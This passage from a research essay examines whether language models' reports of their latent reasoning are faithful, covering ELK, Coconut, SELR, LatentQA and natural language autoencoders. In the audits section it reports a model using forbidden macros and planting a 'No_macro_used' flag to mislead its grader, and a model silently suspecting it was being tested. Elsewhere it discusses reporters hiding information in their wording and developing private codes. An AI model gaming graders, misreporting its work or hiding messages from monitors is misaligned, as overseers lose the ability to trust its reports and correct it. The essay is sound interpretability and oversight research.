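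In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the model's report of its reasoning doesn't match its answer. Tom sails at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the question is how long the return takes. The model answered 2 hours. In a second run, it was given the latent thoughts without the question and wrote 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 ÷ 6 = 5, which is the correct solution. The latent thoughts therefore almost certainly held those numbers, but these steps can't have produced the answer of 2. The mismatch is visible only because the answer is wrong. If the model had reached 5 some other way, the same report would have looked perfect. They accept this, and ask readers to take "self-explainable" to mean that the model can decode its latent thoughts, with no guarantee that the result is its true reasoning.

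### Training the reporter also trains the reasoner

In the pens example, the reasoner was fixed, so a label was either right or wrong about it. In SELR, the CoT loss passes back through the latent thoughts into the weights that produced them, so a label changes the reasoning it is supposed to describe.

Learning to report also improved accuracy on the problems themselves. When Zhao and colleagues trained the image model on the answer loss alone, it averaged 61.50%, worse than the original model. Adding the CoT loss raised the average to 63.72%. On arithmetic, leaving step-by-step decoding out of the first phase cut accuracy from 42.46% to 37.98%.

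Other developers use reports mainly to improve the latent reasoning. *CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small separate decoder to a model that answers questions about images. The decoder learns to write the next reasoning step from each latent thought, and its training signal flows back into the reasoner. The developers discard the decoder after training. *LatentRAG* (2026) trains a system that looks things up in documents to decode its latent thoughts, partly for transparency and partly to improve them.

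The pens reasoner discounts a single pen to 2.25, while the label is 36. If builders applied the CoT loss to it, training could lower the loss by changing the reasoner so that it computes 36 first. The label, which was wrong when GPT-4 wrote it, would then be true. That would be good for anyone who wants honest reports, though it gives up some of the freedom that made latent reasoning attractive.

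Training could also lower the loss by leaving the 2.25 route in place and adding 36 to some part of the latent thoughts that only the second run uses. The report would then describe the vectors accurately but be wrong about where the 27 came from. The CoT loss would fall in either case, so distinguishing the two outcomes requires finding out which parts of the latent thoughts the answer depends on.

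### How well latent thoughts match the written steps

Researchers have looked for written steps inside Coconut and CODI, which learn from traces but are not trained to decode their own latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first tested whether the models need these thoughts. They trained both designs on GPT-2 and the billion-parameter Llama, with six latent thoughts per model, then cut the reasoning short to see whether the answer changed. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent thoughts. Models that write out their steps needed between 47% and 98% of those steps.

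This agrees with what Aswal and colleagues found when they deleted Coconut's latent thoughts, and it is a problem for anyone collecting labels. Each of those puzzles comes with a correct written trace, but there may be hardly any latent reasoning for the trace to describe, because the model seems to determine most of the answer while processing the question.

On arithmetic, the models did need at least some of their latent thoughts, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the written steps in the latent thoughts. They converted each thought into the ten vocabulary tokens closest to it and searched backwards from the answer. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The correct solution is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut's latent thoughts, 30 appeared near the top of the list early on and 40 appeared a few thoughts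 later, so the search counted the trace as found. It ignored the plus and times signs because latent thoughts rarely encode them.

In the GPT-2 Coconut, the search found the dataset's own solution for 54% of correct answers. The figure rose to 65% when Dilgren and Wiegreffe also accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when they also let the search take numbers from the question, which is reasonable because the model can read those directly. For the other three models, the final figure was between 65% and 71%. As a check, they searched for solutions to unrelated problems and found one only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five tries.

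The increase from 54% to 65% is the closest thing here to a measured rate of bad labels. For about one in nine correct answers, the search could find a valid solution but not the one in the dataset. Some of these cases could be luck, since a longer list of solutions gives the search more chances to match. Even so, the rate is far above the error rate Christiano and colleagues hoped for.

The search also found a correct solution in the latent thoughts for 24% to 36% of wrong answers, though those thoughts encoded an incorrect solution more strongly. A reporter trained on correct traces might well pick out the correct solution, as SELR did with Tom's ship.

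Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that a linear map could turn latent thoughts into something close to the hidden states of a model writing out the same steps. They also found that a small edit to an early latent thought could change up to 24.1% of answers. They conclude that latent thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of the written steps.

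Some of their other results make that hard to accept in full. Removing every latent thought changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing the latent thoughts with those from a different problem changed 2.5% of answers, while doing the same with a written chain of thought changed 95%. A latent thought can closely resemble a written step even when the answer depends little on it.

Aswal and colleagues tested this directly with models that lack the mechanism. One was a GPT-2 trained through Coconut's stages with fixed, learned tokens in place of latent thoughts, so no hidden state fed into the next step. The numbers they decoded at those positions matched the written intermediate results more often than CODI's did. Yet this model relied less on those positions than CODI did. Removing the tokens lowered its accuracy by 5 points, from 26.4% to 21.4%, whereas removing CODI's latent thoughts lowered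 CODI's accuracy by 16 points, from 41.8% to 25.6%.

Another of their models, a Coconut that randomly revisited other stages during training, did better without its latent thoughts (39.1%) than with them (30.8%). In every model, the match between each latent thought and the written step in the same position got much worse at later positions. This is a problem for labels that pair one latent thought with one written step, as SELR's first phase does, although SELR trains its latent thoughts to fit the pairing.

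Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Strongly amplifying certain directions in the latent thoughts changed some answers even on puzzles that Coconut could solve without them, so they don't think a model simply uses its latent thoughts or ignores them. If someone reads the number 48 in a latent thought, it might be the number the model used, a by-product of learning from written solutions, or something in between. Reading the thought more carefully won't settle which.

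### Planted content

Researchers can avoid guessing the labels by asking only about things they put into the model themselves. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) train a second language model, the decoder, to answer questions about a first model's hidden states. For each training example, they give the first model a control prompt, such as an instruction to adopt a persona or pursue a goal, and save its hidden states. The label is the answer to a question about that prompt, such as which persona it specified. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting language models, an off-the-shelf model writes the control prompts, questions and answers.

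The decoder did better than competing methods at tasks such as uncovering a hidden system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Researchers can check the answers to these tasks exactly, so the tasks count as known-answer cases.

But the researchers know only what the prompt contained, not what the model did with it. They could use a control prompt to tell the pens reasoner to discount one pen before multiplying, and then label it as having discounted first. If the reasoner multiplied first anyway, the label would be wrong for the same reason as GPT-4's solutions. The builders could also put the answer, 27, into the prompt. They would then know that the reasoner had the answer available, but not whether it copied the answer or calculated it.

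Planted content can therefore provide labels for anything that fits in a prompt, but not for what the model works out for itself, which includes most of what people mean by its reasoning. It also misses anything the model learned in training without the researchers' knowledge, such as the leaked answers. A decoder trained on planted examples might still learn to read hidden states in general, and so be able to read reasoning too. *Activation Oracles* (2025) notes that earlier decoders were trained on narrow tasks, such as reading a model's beliefs about its user, and tested on similar ones, so it uses a wider mix of training tasks. Natural language autoencoders don't need such labels, because they score a description by how well another model can rebuild the hidden vector from it.

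### Labels from experiments on the model

A label can also come from changing something and seeing what the model does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) made labels this way and trained models to predict them in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.

In one experiment they gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, four-option multiple-choice questions with and without a final line such as "Hint: A", which named an option at random. The label for each question recorded whether the hint changed the answer, and to what. They chose the examples so that the answer changed about half the time. Before training on these labels, Qwen rarely acknowledged the hint's influence, like the models that Eftekharizadeh questioned about an expert's opinion. It predicted a change only 8.6% of the time and matched the full label in 8.9% of cases. After training, it matched the label in 83.4%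 of cases. A Llama model trained on the same labels about Qwen matched it in 58.1%.

Another experiment used activation patching, which changes the model's hidden states. The model reads "Paris is the capital of" and predicts "France". The researchers then take a hidden vector from a run on "Rome is the capital of" and insert it into the Paris run. They record whether the prediction changes, for instance to "Italy", and use the result as the label. The trained Qwen matched 64.0% of the labels, compared with 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% for the untrained Qwen.

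They also trained models to say what a given direction in the hidden states responds to. For example, a good description of a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" is "city names". An automated search chose as labels the descriptions that best predicted where the direction was active, and some of these labels were poor. On average, the trained model's own descriptions predicted the activity slightly better than the labels it had learned from, scoring 45.1 against 43.3. The mistakes in the labels had no pattern that a reporter could easily learn, so training largely averaged them out.

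Unlike a written trace, these labels describe the model in question. A person who sees the question, the hint and the answer often can't tell whether Qwen would have answered differently without the hint, so a reporter that repeats that person's guess will get many labels wrong. Llama's 58.1% suggests that another model can still learn to predict a good share of the labels from outside.

To keep their labels true, Li and colleagues ran the experiments on a fixed model and trained a copy of it to predict the results. Strictly speaking, the copy therefore reports on the model it was before training. If they had trained the original, as SELR does, its behaviour might have drifted away from the labels. They also say that people should check such reports against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

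An experiment can provide a label wherever someone can change one thing and run the model again. It can establish that the answer depends on the hint, but it doesn't show the steps that led from the hint to the answer. It can also miss a real cause. Aswal and colleagues point out that language models often have several ways of producing the same output, so removing one may leave the answer unchanged and make that one look irrelevant. Researchers can easily test a hint they inserted, but they won't test an influence that nobody suspects, so it gets no label.

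For a latent reasoner, the nearest equivalent is a second method from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, which doesn't need a known solution. It reads a number from a latent thought, such as 48, and looks for a calculation that could have produced it, such as 4 × 12 for four boxes of a dozen eggs. It then changes the question, say to five boxes, and checks whether the number in that latent thought becomes 60. The method runs three such tests on each step. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, it recovered a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one test, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three.

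A similar change to the question could expose the leaked answers in the pens example without anyone reading a vector. If the question asks for twenty pens, a reasoner that calculates should answer 45, and one that recalls the leaked answer might still answer 27. But changing the question can't show that the answer depends on what a latent thought contains, because a 48 that the model computes but never uses would also change to 60. To test for that dependence, researchers have to change the latent thought itself, as Li and colleagues did with the hidden states behind "Paris".

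The method also recovered the chains behind wrong answers, where people would most want labels, much less often than those behind correct ones. The gap was as much as 62 percentage points in the GPT-2 Coconut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested the method on 460 problems, selected because every number in them was distinct and short enough to be a single token. They warn that the readable steps may be there only because Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, and that the method could fail on a model that learned to reason in vectors during its first stage of training.

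## Whether a report draws on the hidden reasoning or on the question and answer

Even accurate labels can't distinguish a translator, which reports the hidden reasoning, from a simulator that guesses it correctly from the question and answer. To predict how a reporter will behave where nobody has labels, researchers also need to know what its reports depend on.

### What a self-reporter has to work with

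A human simulator needs the question, the answer and some knowledge of how people explain answers of that kind. A model reporting on its own reasoning usually has all three. The question and answer are still in its input when someone asks it to explain itself, and it has learned what a worked solution looks like from a huge amount of human writing.

Christiano and colleagues attached the reporter to the predictor so that the two share computation. They thought the amount of computation this saves a direct translator might grow as AI systems get bigger. But the human simulator also uses the shared computation, at least to get the predicted video. Sharing weights gives the reporter access to the hidden reasoning, but training may still produce a reporter that doesn't use it.

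Christiano and colleagues also treat the ability to predict what people would say about a subject as good evidence that a model understands questions about it. A language model with that ability has most of what it needs to simulate what a person would say. They worried that as models become harder to understand, it would be less clear whether a model's words explain its own beliefs or just predict a person's answer.

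A self-reporter can also produce its report by solving the problem again, which SELR makes harder by hiding the question. The report can be true if the model's weights make it likely to discount one pen first and it does so both times. On the leaked problems, this method would give a false report, because the model recalled 27 the first time but would probably do the arithmetic when asked to explain.

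### Measuring dependence

A report depends on the hidden reasoning if changing that reasoning, and nothing else, would change the report. A natural first attempt at measuring this uses conditional mutual information. Let *X* be the question, *Z* the latent thoughts and *R* the report:

$$I(R;Z\mid X)=H(Z\mid X)-H(Z\mid R,X)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives how much the report reduces a reader's uncertainty about the latent thoughts if the reader already knows the question.

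This doesn't work for a model like Coconut, which makes no random choices between its latent thoughts and so always produces the same ones for a given question. Someone who knows the question and has a copy of the model has no uncertainty about the latent thoughts for a report to reduce. Both terms are therefore zero, and even a perfect translator scores zero. If the question is left out, a simulator's reports share a lot of information with the latent thoughts even if it never reads them, because both vary from question to question.

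The way around this is to replace the latent thoughts directly. Researchers run the reasoner on a question *x* and keep its latent thoughts *z* and its answer *a*. They then ask for a report twice with the same question and answer in view, once with *z* in place and once with different latent thoughts, *z′*. The dependence score is the average difference between the two:

$$D=\mathbb{E}\Big[d\big(p(r\mid x,a,z),\;p(r\mid x,a,z')\big)\Big]$$

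Here *p* gives the probability of each possible report *r*, and *d* is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The distance is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when no report has a nonzero probability in both.

A pure simulator ignores the latent thoughts, so it scores 0. Suppose another reporter reads the latent thoughts 30% of the time and otherwise writes the textbook solution. When the latent thoughts hold 36, it always reports 36. When they hold 2.25, it reports 2.25 with probability 0.3 and 36 with probability 0.7. Its score is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

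The answer has to stay fixed when *z′* replaces the original latent thoughts. Otherwise the new thoughts might change the answer, and a simulator would explain the new answer and appear to depend on the hidden reasoning. If *z′* comes from another problem, it contains that problem's numbers, and a reporter could write a textbook solution around them. A reporter that never sees the question, like SELR's, might well do this. A fairer *z′* comes from solving the same question another way, for instance by prompting the pens reasoner to discount one pen first and saving its latent thoughts.

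Researchers should also make the same swap while letting the answer vary. Answers rarely changed when Chang and colleagues swapped in latent thoughts from other problems. If a report changes far more than the answer does, it may be describing content that the reasoner hardly used. A model may also settle its answer while reading the question, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe found on logic puzzles. The reasoning is then in the hidden states at the question's tokens, and researchers would have to replace those too, or a truthful reporter could score 0.

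### Hidden states as a random seed

A high score doesn't show that a reporter translates the hidden state, because a simulator can also score well by using that state as a random seed to choose among plausible stories. The Alignment Research Center raised this counterexample against contest entries that proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, it is still simpler with the seed added.

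Suppose a seeded simulator gives either 36 or 2.25 for the pens, depending on whether some digit in the latent thoughts is even or odd. Researchers replace latent thoughts from the 36 route with ones from the 2.25 route.

| Reporter | Report changes after the swap | Report is right both before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100% | 100% |
| Human simulator | 0% | 0% |
| Seeded simulator | 50% | 25% |

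The seeded simulator changes its report half the time, but half of those changes go the wrong way, from 2.25 to 36. These errors are visible in the right-hand column only because the researchers know which route each set of latent thoughts came from. Such labels are needed to check whether the report changes correctly, but not whether it changes at all.

Some entrants tried to avoid labels by requiring the reports to be useful to another model. In the most common version, the second model tries to guess the predictor's hidden state from the reporter's answers. A seeded simulator's answers should be of little help, because working backwards from a story to the seed that chose it could be very hard. The Center replied that the reporter could pass hidden information to the second model in its wording or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Entrants then suggested limits on wording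 and checks for consistency, but the Center thought a reporter might still hide information in its choice among plausible stories.

### Descriptions that the input text could have supplied

Several tools turn a model's hidden vectors into sentences, and the obvious test is whether they do better than a model that reads only the original text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran this test on LatentQA, which uses a trained decoder, and Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden vector into a model with no special training and has the model describe it. They used six sets of questions from earlier evaluations, some of which asked for the currency of a country mentioned in the text.

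With Llama 3.1 as both the model under study and the describer, the trained decoder averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same Llama also averaged 64% when it saw only the text and the question. With Ministral, the decoder averaged 61%, Patchscopes 27%, and the text-only baseline 68%. The tools could have been reading the hidden states, but we can't tell from this test, because a model with no access to those states did as well or better.

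They also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from hidden vectors, then had Llama answer from the reconstruction. On most of the six tasks, Llama was nearly as accurate as the decoder, so a decoder could do well by recovering the text and reasoning from it.

To give the model under study knowledge that the decoder lacked, the researchers invented people, wrote biographies for them and trained only the model under study on the biographies. In one version, each person's details fitted stereotypes about their name, and the decoder got the country of origin right 72% of the time. When the details were shuffled, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the stereotypes more closely than they matched what the model under study had learned. With fantasy names and details, both tools scored 0%.

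They then taught the fantasy details to the describer but not to the model under study. Faithful descriptions should have scored 0%, since the vectors came from a model that had not been trained on these people, but the tools scored between 12% and 50%. The describer recognised the names and answered from its own training, much as a human simulator answers with what people expect. A self-reporter has the same knowledge as the reasoner, so it wouldn't make this particular mistake. But that shared knowledge would also make it harder for researchers to detect when a self-report comes from general knowledge instead of the hidden states.

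These results come from 8-billion-parameter models and mostly factual questions. Training the describer on the same kind of material as the model under study also raised its scores well above zero, which could mean that it read the hidden reasoning better or that it guessed better.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method very close to the contest proposal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to understand, which together form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single hidden vector without the text that produced it and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone.

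$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim \text{AV}(h)$$

Here *h* is the hidden vector, AV the verbaliser, *z* the description and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns to reduce the reconstruction error *L* directly. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a more accurate reconstruction. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − *L*/*V*, where *V* is the error from always guessing the average vector. A perfect reconstruction of every vector scores 1.

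Untrained copies produced nonsense, so training starts with examples. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features a language model would probably be using to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from the hidden vectors, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vectors from the lists. This stage alone explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised that to between 60% and 80%. So training on one model's guesses about another, based only on the text, was enough to reach about half of the final score. Those guesses are the kind of label a human simulator would match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the examples bias the descriptions in unknown ways that they didn't study carefully.

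They prefer this method to asking the model a follow-up question because a model answering a follow-up can reread the whole conversation and notice things it missed the first time, and it may not answer honestly. The verbaliser receives only one vector, so they expect it to have less opportunity to make new inferences, and it is rewarded for conveying what the vector holds. But it starts with all of the original model's knowledge, and they accept that it could infer and describe things that aren't in the vector.

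#### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs when checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. Opus answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. Attribution graphs, a separate technique for estimating which internal features influenced an output, supported this explanation. The descriptions come close to what people want from a report of reasoning, because they trace the answer to an earlier calculation even though the conversation suggests it came from the tool.

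During training, another model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a macro in a task that forbade them, then added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". According to the NLA descriptions, this was a way to mislead the grader, an idea that appeared nowhere in the model's output.

In the largest study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its writing. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

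Nobody knows what the model believed, so there were no labels, and the experiments instead changed things that ought to affect the belief. Pushing the model's hidden states towards "this is a test" produced more flags, and pushing them the other way produced fewer. More realistic prompts produced fewer flags or the same number. This is a dependence test with a predicted direction, which a seeded simulator would fail. It shows that the flags rise and fall with the model's suspicion, but a 20% flag rate doesn't mean the model thinks a test is 20% likely.

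They also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model used. Opus was completing a rhyme after "grab it", and the descriptions at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the descriptions to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the hidden vector, and applied the change. Opus then often ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time.

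#### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. To measure these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model extract the claims about that text and check each one. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean royal history, one description named a relevant historical record that the passage never mentioned.

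True claims were more likely to reappear in descriptions taken at neighbouring words. On average, deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to check individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued, so improving the reconstruction didn't make the descriptions more accurate. Only claims about the text could be checked, not the claims people would rely on in an audit, about what the model was thinking.

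### What rebuilding a vector rules out

The reconstruction reward does rule out a reporter that ignores the hidden state. If the descriptions were unrelated to the vector, the reconstructor could do no better than guess the average, and the score would be 0. A score of 0.7 therefore means the descriptions carry a good deal of information about the vector.

There is also direct evidence that this information goes beyond the input text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the same text to three versions of one model, each with a small add-on that makes it hint at a different secret word without saying it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trained on the original model produced a different answer for each version. The text and the NLA were the same each time, so the differences must come from the hidden states. *Verbalizing Activation Differences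 with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's vectors from those of models with secret words, describes the difference and recovers the secret word for most of the models.

NLAs can also bring out what a model fails to notice when it reads. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to report hidden attributes of documents, such as the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of a few of its own hidden vectors than with the document. This shows that the descriptions add something to a plain reading by the same model, but not that they give access to anything private, since the clues were in the text.

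The reward doesn't require a description to be about reasoning. The input determines the hidden state, so a good reconstructor could recompute the state from a description that copied out the input. For the pens problem, a reporter could write "twelve pens at 3 dollars each, 25% off", and a reconstructor able to rerun the reasoner would arrive at the same latent thoughts, including the 2.25. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the report would contain no reasoning. This is another form of the failure of conditional mutual information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some copying in their descriptions, but their training texts are longer than 500 tokens, too long for a description to copy in full, whereas a short maths problem would fit easily.

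The reward also does little to discourage individual false claims. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that in general a sentence can pick out the right vector but wrongly explain what it does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on a publicly released NLA, using its own reconstructor to judge between descriptions. The reconstructor picked the right description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. It picked the original over a fluent copy with one false claim only 60.2% of the time across 35 cases, about one and a half standard errors above chance. The false claims were about the conversation, which anyone can check, and Denamganaï calls this the easiest case.

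Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed claims one at a time in descriptions from another released NLA and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It did for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That is a lower bound on the share of claims grounded in the vectors, since the test also missed many things the vectors were known to hold. Rewording a description barely hurt the reconstruction, but hiding the description's content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend on the gist.

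The accuracy of a report of reasoning often depends on a single detail. "Finds the price of twelve pens at a discount, with 36 as an intermediate result" has nearly the same gist as the description with 2.25 in place of 36. If NLAs work the same way on latent thoughts as on ordinary hidden states, both descriptions might score almost equally well, even though they report different reasoning.

Evidence for the Alignment Research Center's worry about smuggled information is mixed. In small artificial setups where Dingeto knew exactly what each vector should hold, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard training runs. The verbaliser's text was false, but the reconstructor had learned to use the false wording to rebuild the vector. A separately trained reconstructor couldn't use most of these codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such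 codes in full-sized models, where paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French did little damage. Denamganaï also found that rewording did very little damage. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough training would eventually produce hidden codes.

### Only part of a model's content is ready for report

Even an honest self-reporter may be unable to describe some of what it computes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a Claude model's hidden states that the model is ready to put into words. For each word in the vocabulary, they averaged over 1,000 texts to estimate the direction in the hidden state that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any moment, and together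 they account for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. The paper calls this part the J-space.

Researchers split the model's internal representation of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped the concept it chose for another just before it answered. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 5%.

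The J-space, though a small part of the model's representation, also matters for reasoning. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it represents "spider" without writing it, and replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken step changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% when the rest of the representation was swapped. When the model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out the steps, 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order. So the intermediate steps people would most like a self-report to include are often in a form the model can put into words.

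However, the NLA reward depends little on these steps. If the J-space holds under 10% of the variation, a description could in principle leave it out and still explain about 90%, more than any of Anthropic's NLAs reached. NLAs do still pick up some of this content, as the rabbit example shows.

Other processing seems to bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model said French when asked to name the language, but it wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. They call such processing automatic. It includes recalling a fact in one step, which still worked when they suppressed the J-space.

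Asking a question can also change what the J-space contains. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in the right place, but no number appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there had no effect. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, it answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. The model had been using the line length all along, but represented it in a form it could report only when asked. The answer is therefore good evidence that the model tracks line length, but poor evidence that it had been thinking of the number 46 while it wrote.

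These were ordinary Claude models, and the method finds only concepts that fit in a single token, so latent reasoners may differ. But if the pens reasoner recalls a leaked price the way these models recall a fact, the recall may never reach the part of its hidden state that it can report. The reasoner could easily produce the textbook steps on request, and could sincerely report them even though it didn't use them to get the answer.

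## How reporting reasoning differs from reporting facts about the world

The diamond's location is a fact about the world, while the steps that lead a model to an answer are events inside the model. Christiano and colleagues discuss reasoning only in an appendix, where they conclude that it needs no special technique. Their example is a system that derives new statements from old ones by the fixed rules of propositional logic. Given "the alarm is off" and "if the alarm is off, the door is unlocked", it derives "the door is unlocked". They think each deduction does much the same job as one update in an approximate inference algorithm, which adjusts the probabilities in a Bayes net until they are roughly right. A direct translator would learn what the system's symbols mean and convert its conclusions into human terms, as it would with the nodes of a Bayes net.

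They expect this to hold even if the system uses rules of thumb to choose its next deduction. An earlier version of their report covered deduction and several other ways a predictor might work, and none made an important difference. But they call this argument rough and would want to check it after solving the simpler cases.

Their argument covers reporting facts but not reasoning. A translator that knows the system's symbols can report that the door is unlocked, whichever deductions led there, but they don't argue that it could also report those deductions. In the pens example, their claim covers a reporter that states the price, or even the price of one discounted pen, but not one that explains how the reasoner got from the question to 27.

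### Knowledge in two places

Christiano and colleagues expect trouble when a model builds something new while it reasons. For example, a predictor might train its own small model to simulate quickly how certain objects interact. The small model would also have latent knowledge, and a reporter could reach it only by solving a small version of the ELK problem for each input. The reporter might instead learn to train an inner reporter that answers as people would, which they call the meta-human-simulator.

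They also imagine a predictor with a "cognitive scratchspace", such as pen and paper or a calculator. An inner model chooses how to use the scratchspace to make a good final prediction, and its choices may amount to running an algorithm that builds up its own knowledge. A reporter could then look for knowledge in both the inner model and the algorithm it chose. They think their ideas for eliciting knowledge could apply to each, which would split one ELK problem into two smaller ones. They expect a realistic AI to contain a messy collection of such parts, but see no particular reason to think this makes the problem impossible.

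Suppose a model like Coconut, whose scratchpad is made of vectors, has to find the price at which a shop makes the most profit. Its latent thoughts hold a series of candidate prices with the profit from each, and it chooses 40 dollars. The layers that set up this search may also have represented the fact that the law caps the price at 35 dollars, but not written it into the latent thoughts because the question didn't mention it. A reporter that reads only the latent thoughts could describe the search perfectly without mentioning the cap. SELR's second run could have the same problem, because it receives only the latent thoughts from the first run.

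### Which questions about reasoning are narrow

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knows what is going on. It excludes borderline cases, unfamiliar concepts and events that people have no way to ask about. Reports of reasoning might seem to fall entirely outside it, because they contrast facts about the outside world with claims about what an AI is "trying" to do.

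Christiano and colleagues give an example in which Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris". People would explain this roughly by saying that Bob knows the capital and is inclined to answer honestly. That explanation corresponds to something in Bob's brain, even if nobody knows how that part of the brain works. Suppose someone has hollowed out that part and installed a tiny machine that works out the answer and makes Bob say "Paris". Christiano and colleagues think it would then be unambiguously wrong to report that Bob answered because he learned it in school.

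They treat another case differently. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines influenced his neurons. They would accept "randomness" as the explanation in this case, because people didn't have a more specific explanation that could turn out to be false.

A question about reasoning can be narrow when people already have a definite explanation in mind. The leaked pens problems resemble the machine in Bob's brain, because "it multiplied and then took off the discount" is a definite explanation that is false if the reasoner recalled 27. Asking why the third latent thought points in a particular direction is closer to the random number, because people have no expectation about the answer.

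Narrow elicitation also requires little detail. Christiano and colleagues would accept a reporter that attributed a strange event to chance, or to something beyond human understanding, as long as it didn't give the ordinary explanation. On the leaked problems, a reporter would meet this standard if it said that the reasoner hadn't done the arithmetic, even if it couldn't describe what had happened instead.

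### When a model counts as knowing something

Christiano and colleagues list seven signs that together strongly suggest a model knew the right answer to a question when it gave a wrong one. They don't define knowledge or claim that it requires all seven signs, and they leave the final judgement to people. They wrote the list for facts about the world, but it can also be applied to the pens reasoner, as the table does for four questions. The question about recall concerns the leaked problems.

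| Sign of knowledge | What do the pens cost? | What number did you work out first? | Did you calculate or recall the answer? | Did you want the right price or a good mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question is clearly about something in the outside world | Yes | No | No | No |
| The right and wrong answers are very different | Yes, 27 and 36 | Yes, 2.25 and 36 | Yes, unless it did some of each | Unclear |
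| The thing asked about has observable effects that people roughly understand | Yes, the bill | Only in experiments | Only in experiments | Only where the aims lead to different actions |
| The model understands the words and answers correctly where people can judge | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Hard to test |
| Doing well in training depends on it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Some feature of the computation tracks it, and this helps the model do well | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
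| On this problem, the model's output scores better than it would if the wrong answer were true | Yes | No | No | No |

The reasoner's good score depends on a part of its computation that tracks the price of the pens, because an answer of 27 dollars would score badly if they really cost 36.

The number 2.25 is harder to classify because it is both the price of one discounted pen, which is a fact about the world, and the number this reasoner happened to work out first, which is a fact about the reasoner. The reasoner uses the price to get the total right, but the score would be the same if it had worked out 36 first, because both routes end at 27. The list therefore gives good reason to think the reasoner knows that a discounted pen costs 2.25, but it doesn't show whether the reasoner knows that it used this number to reach 27.

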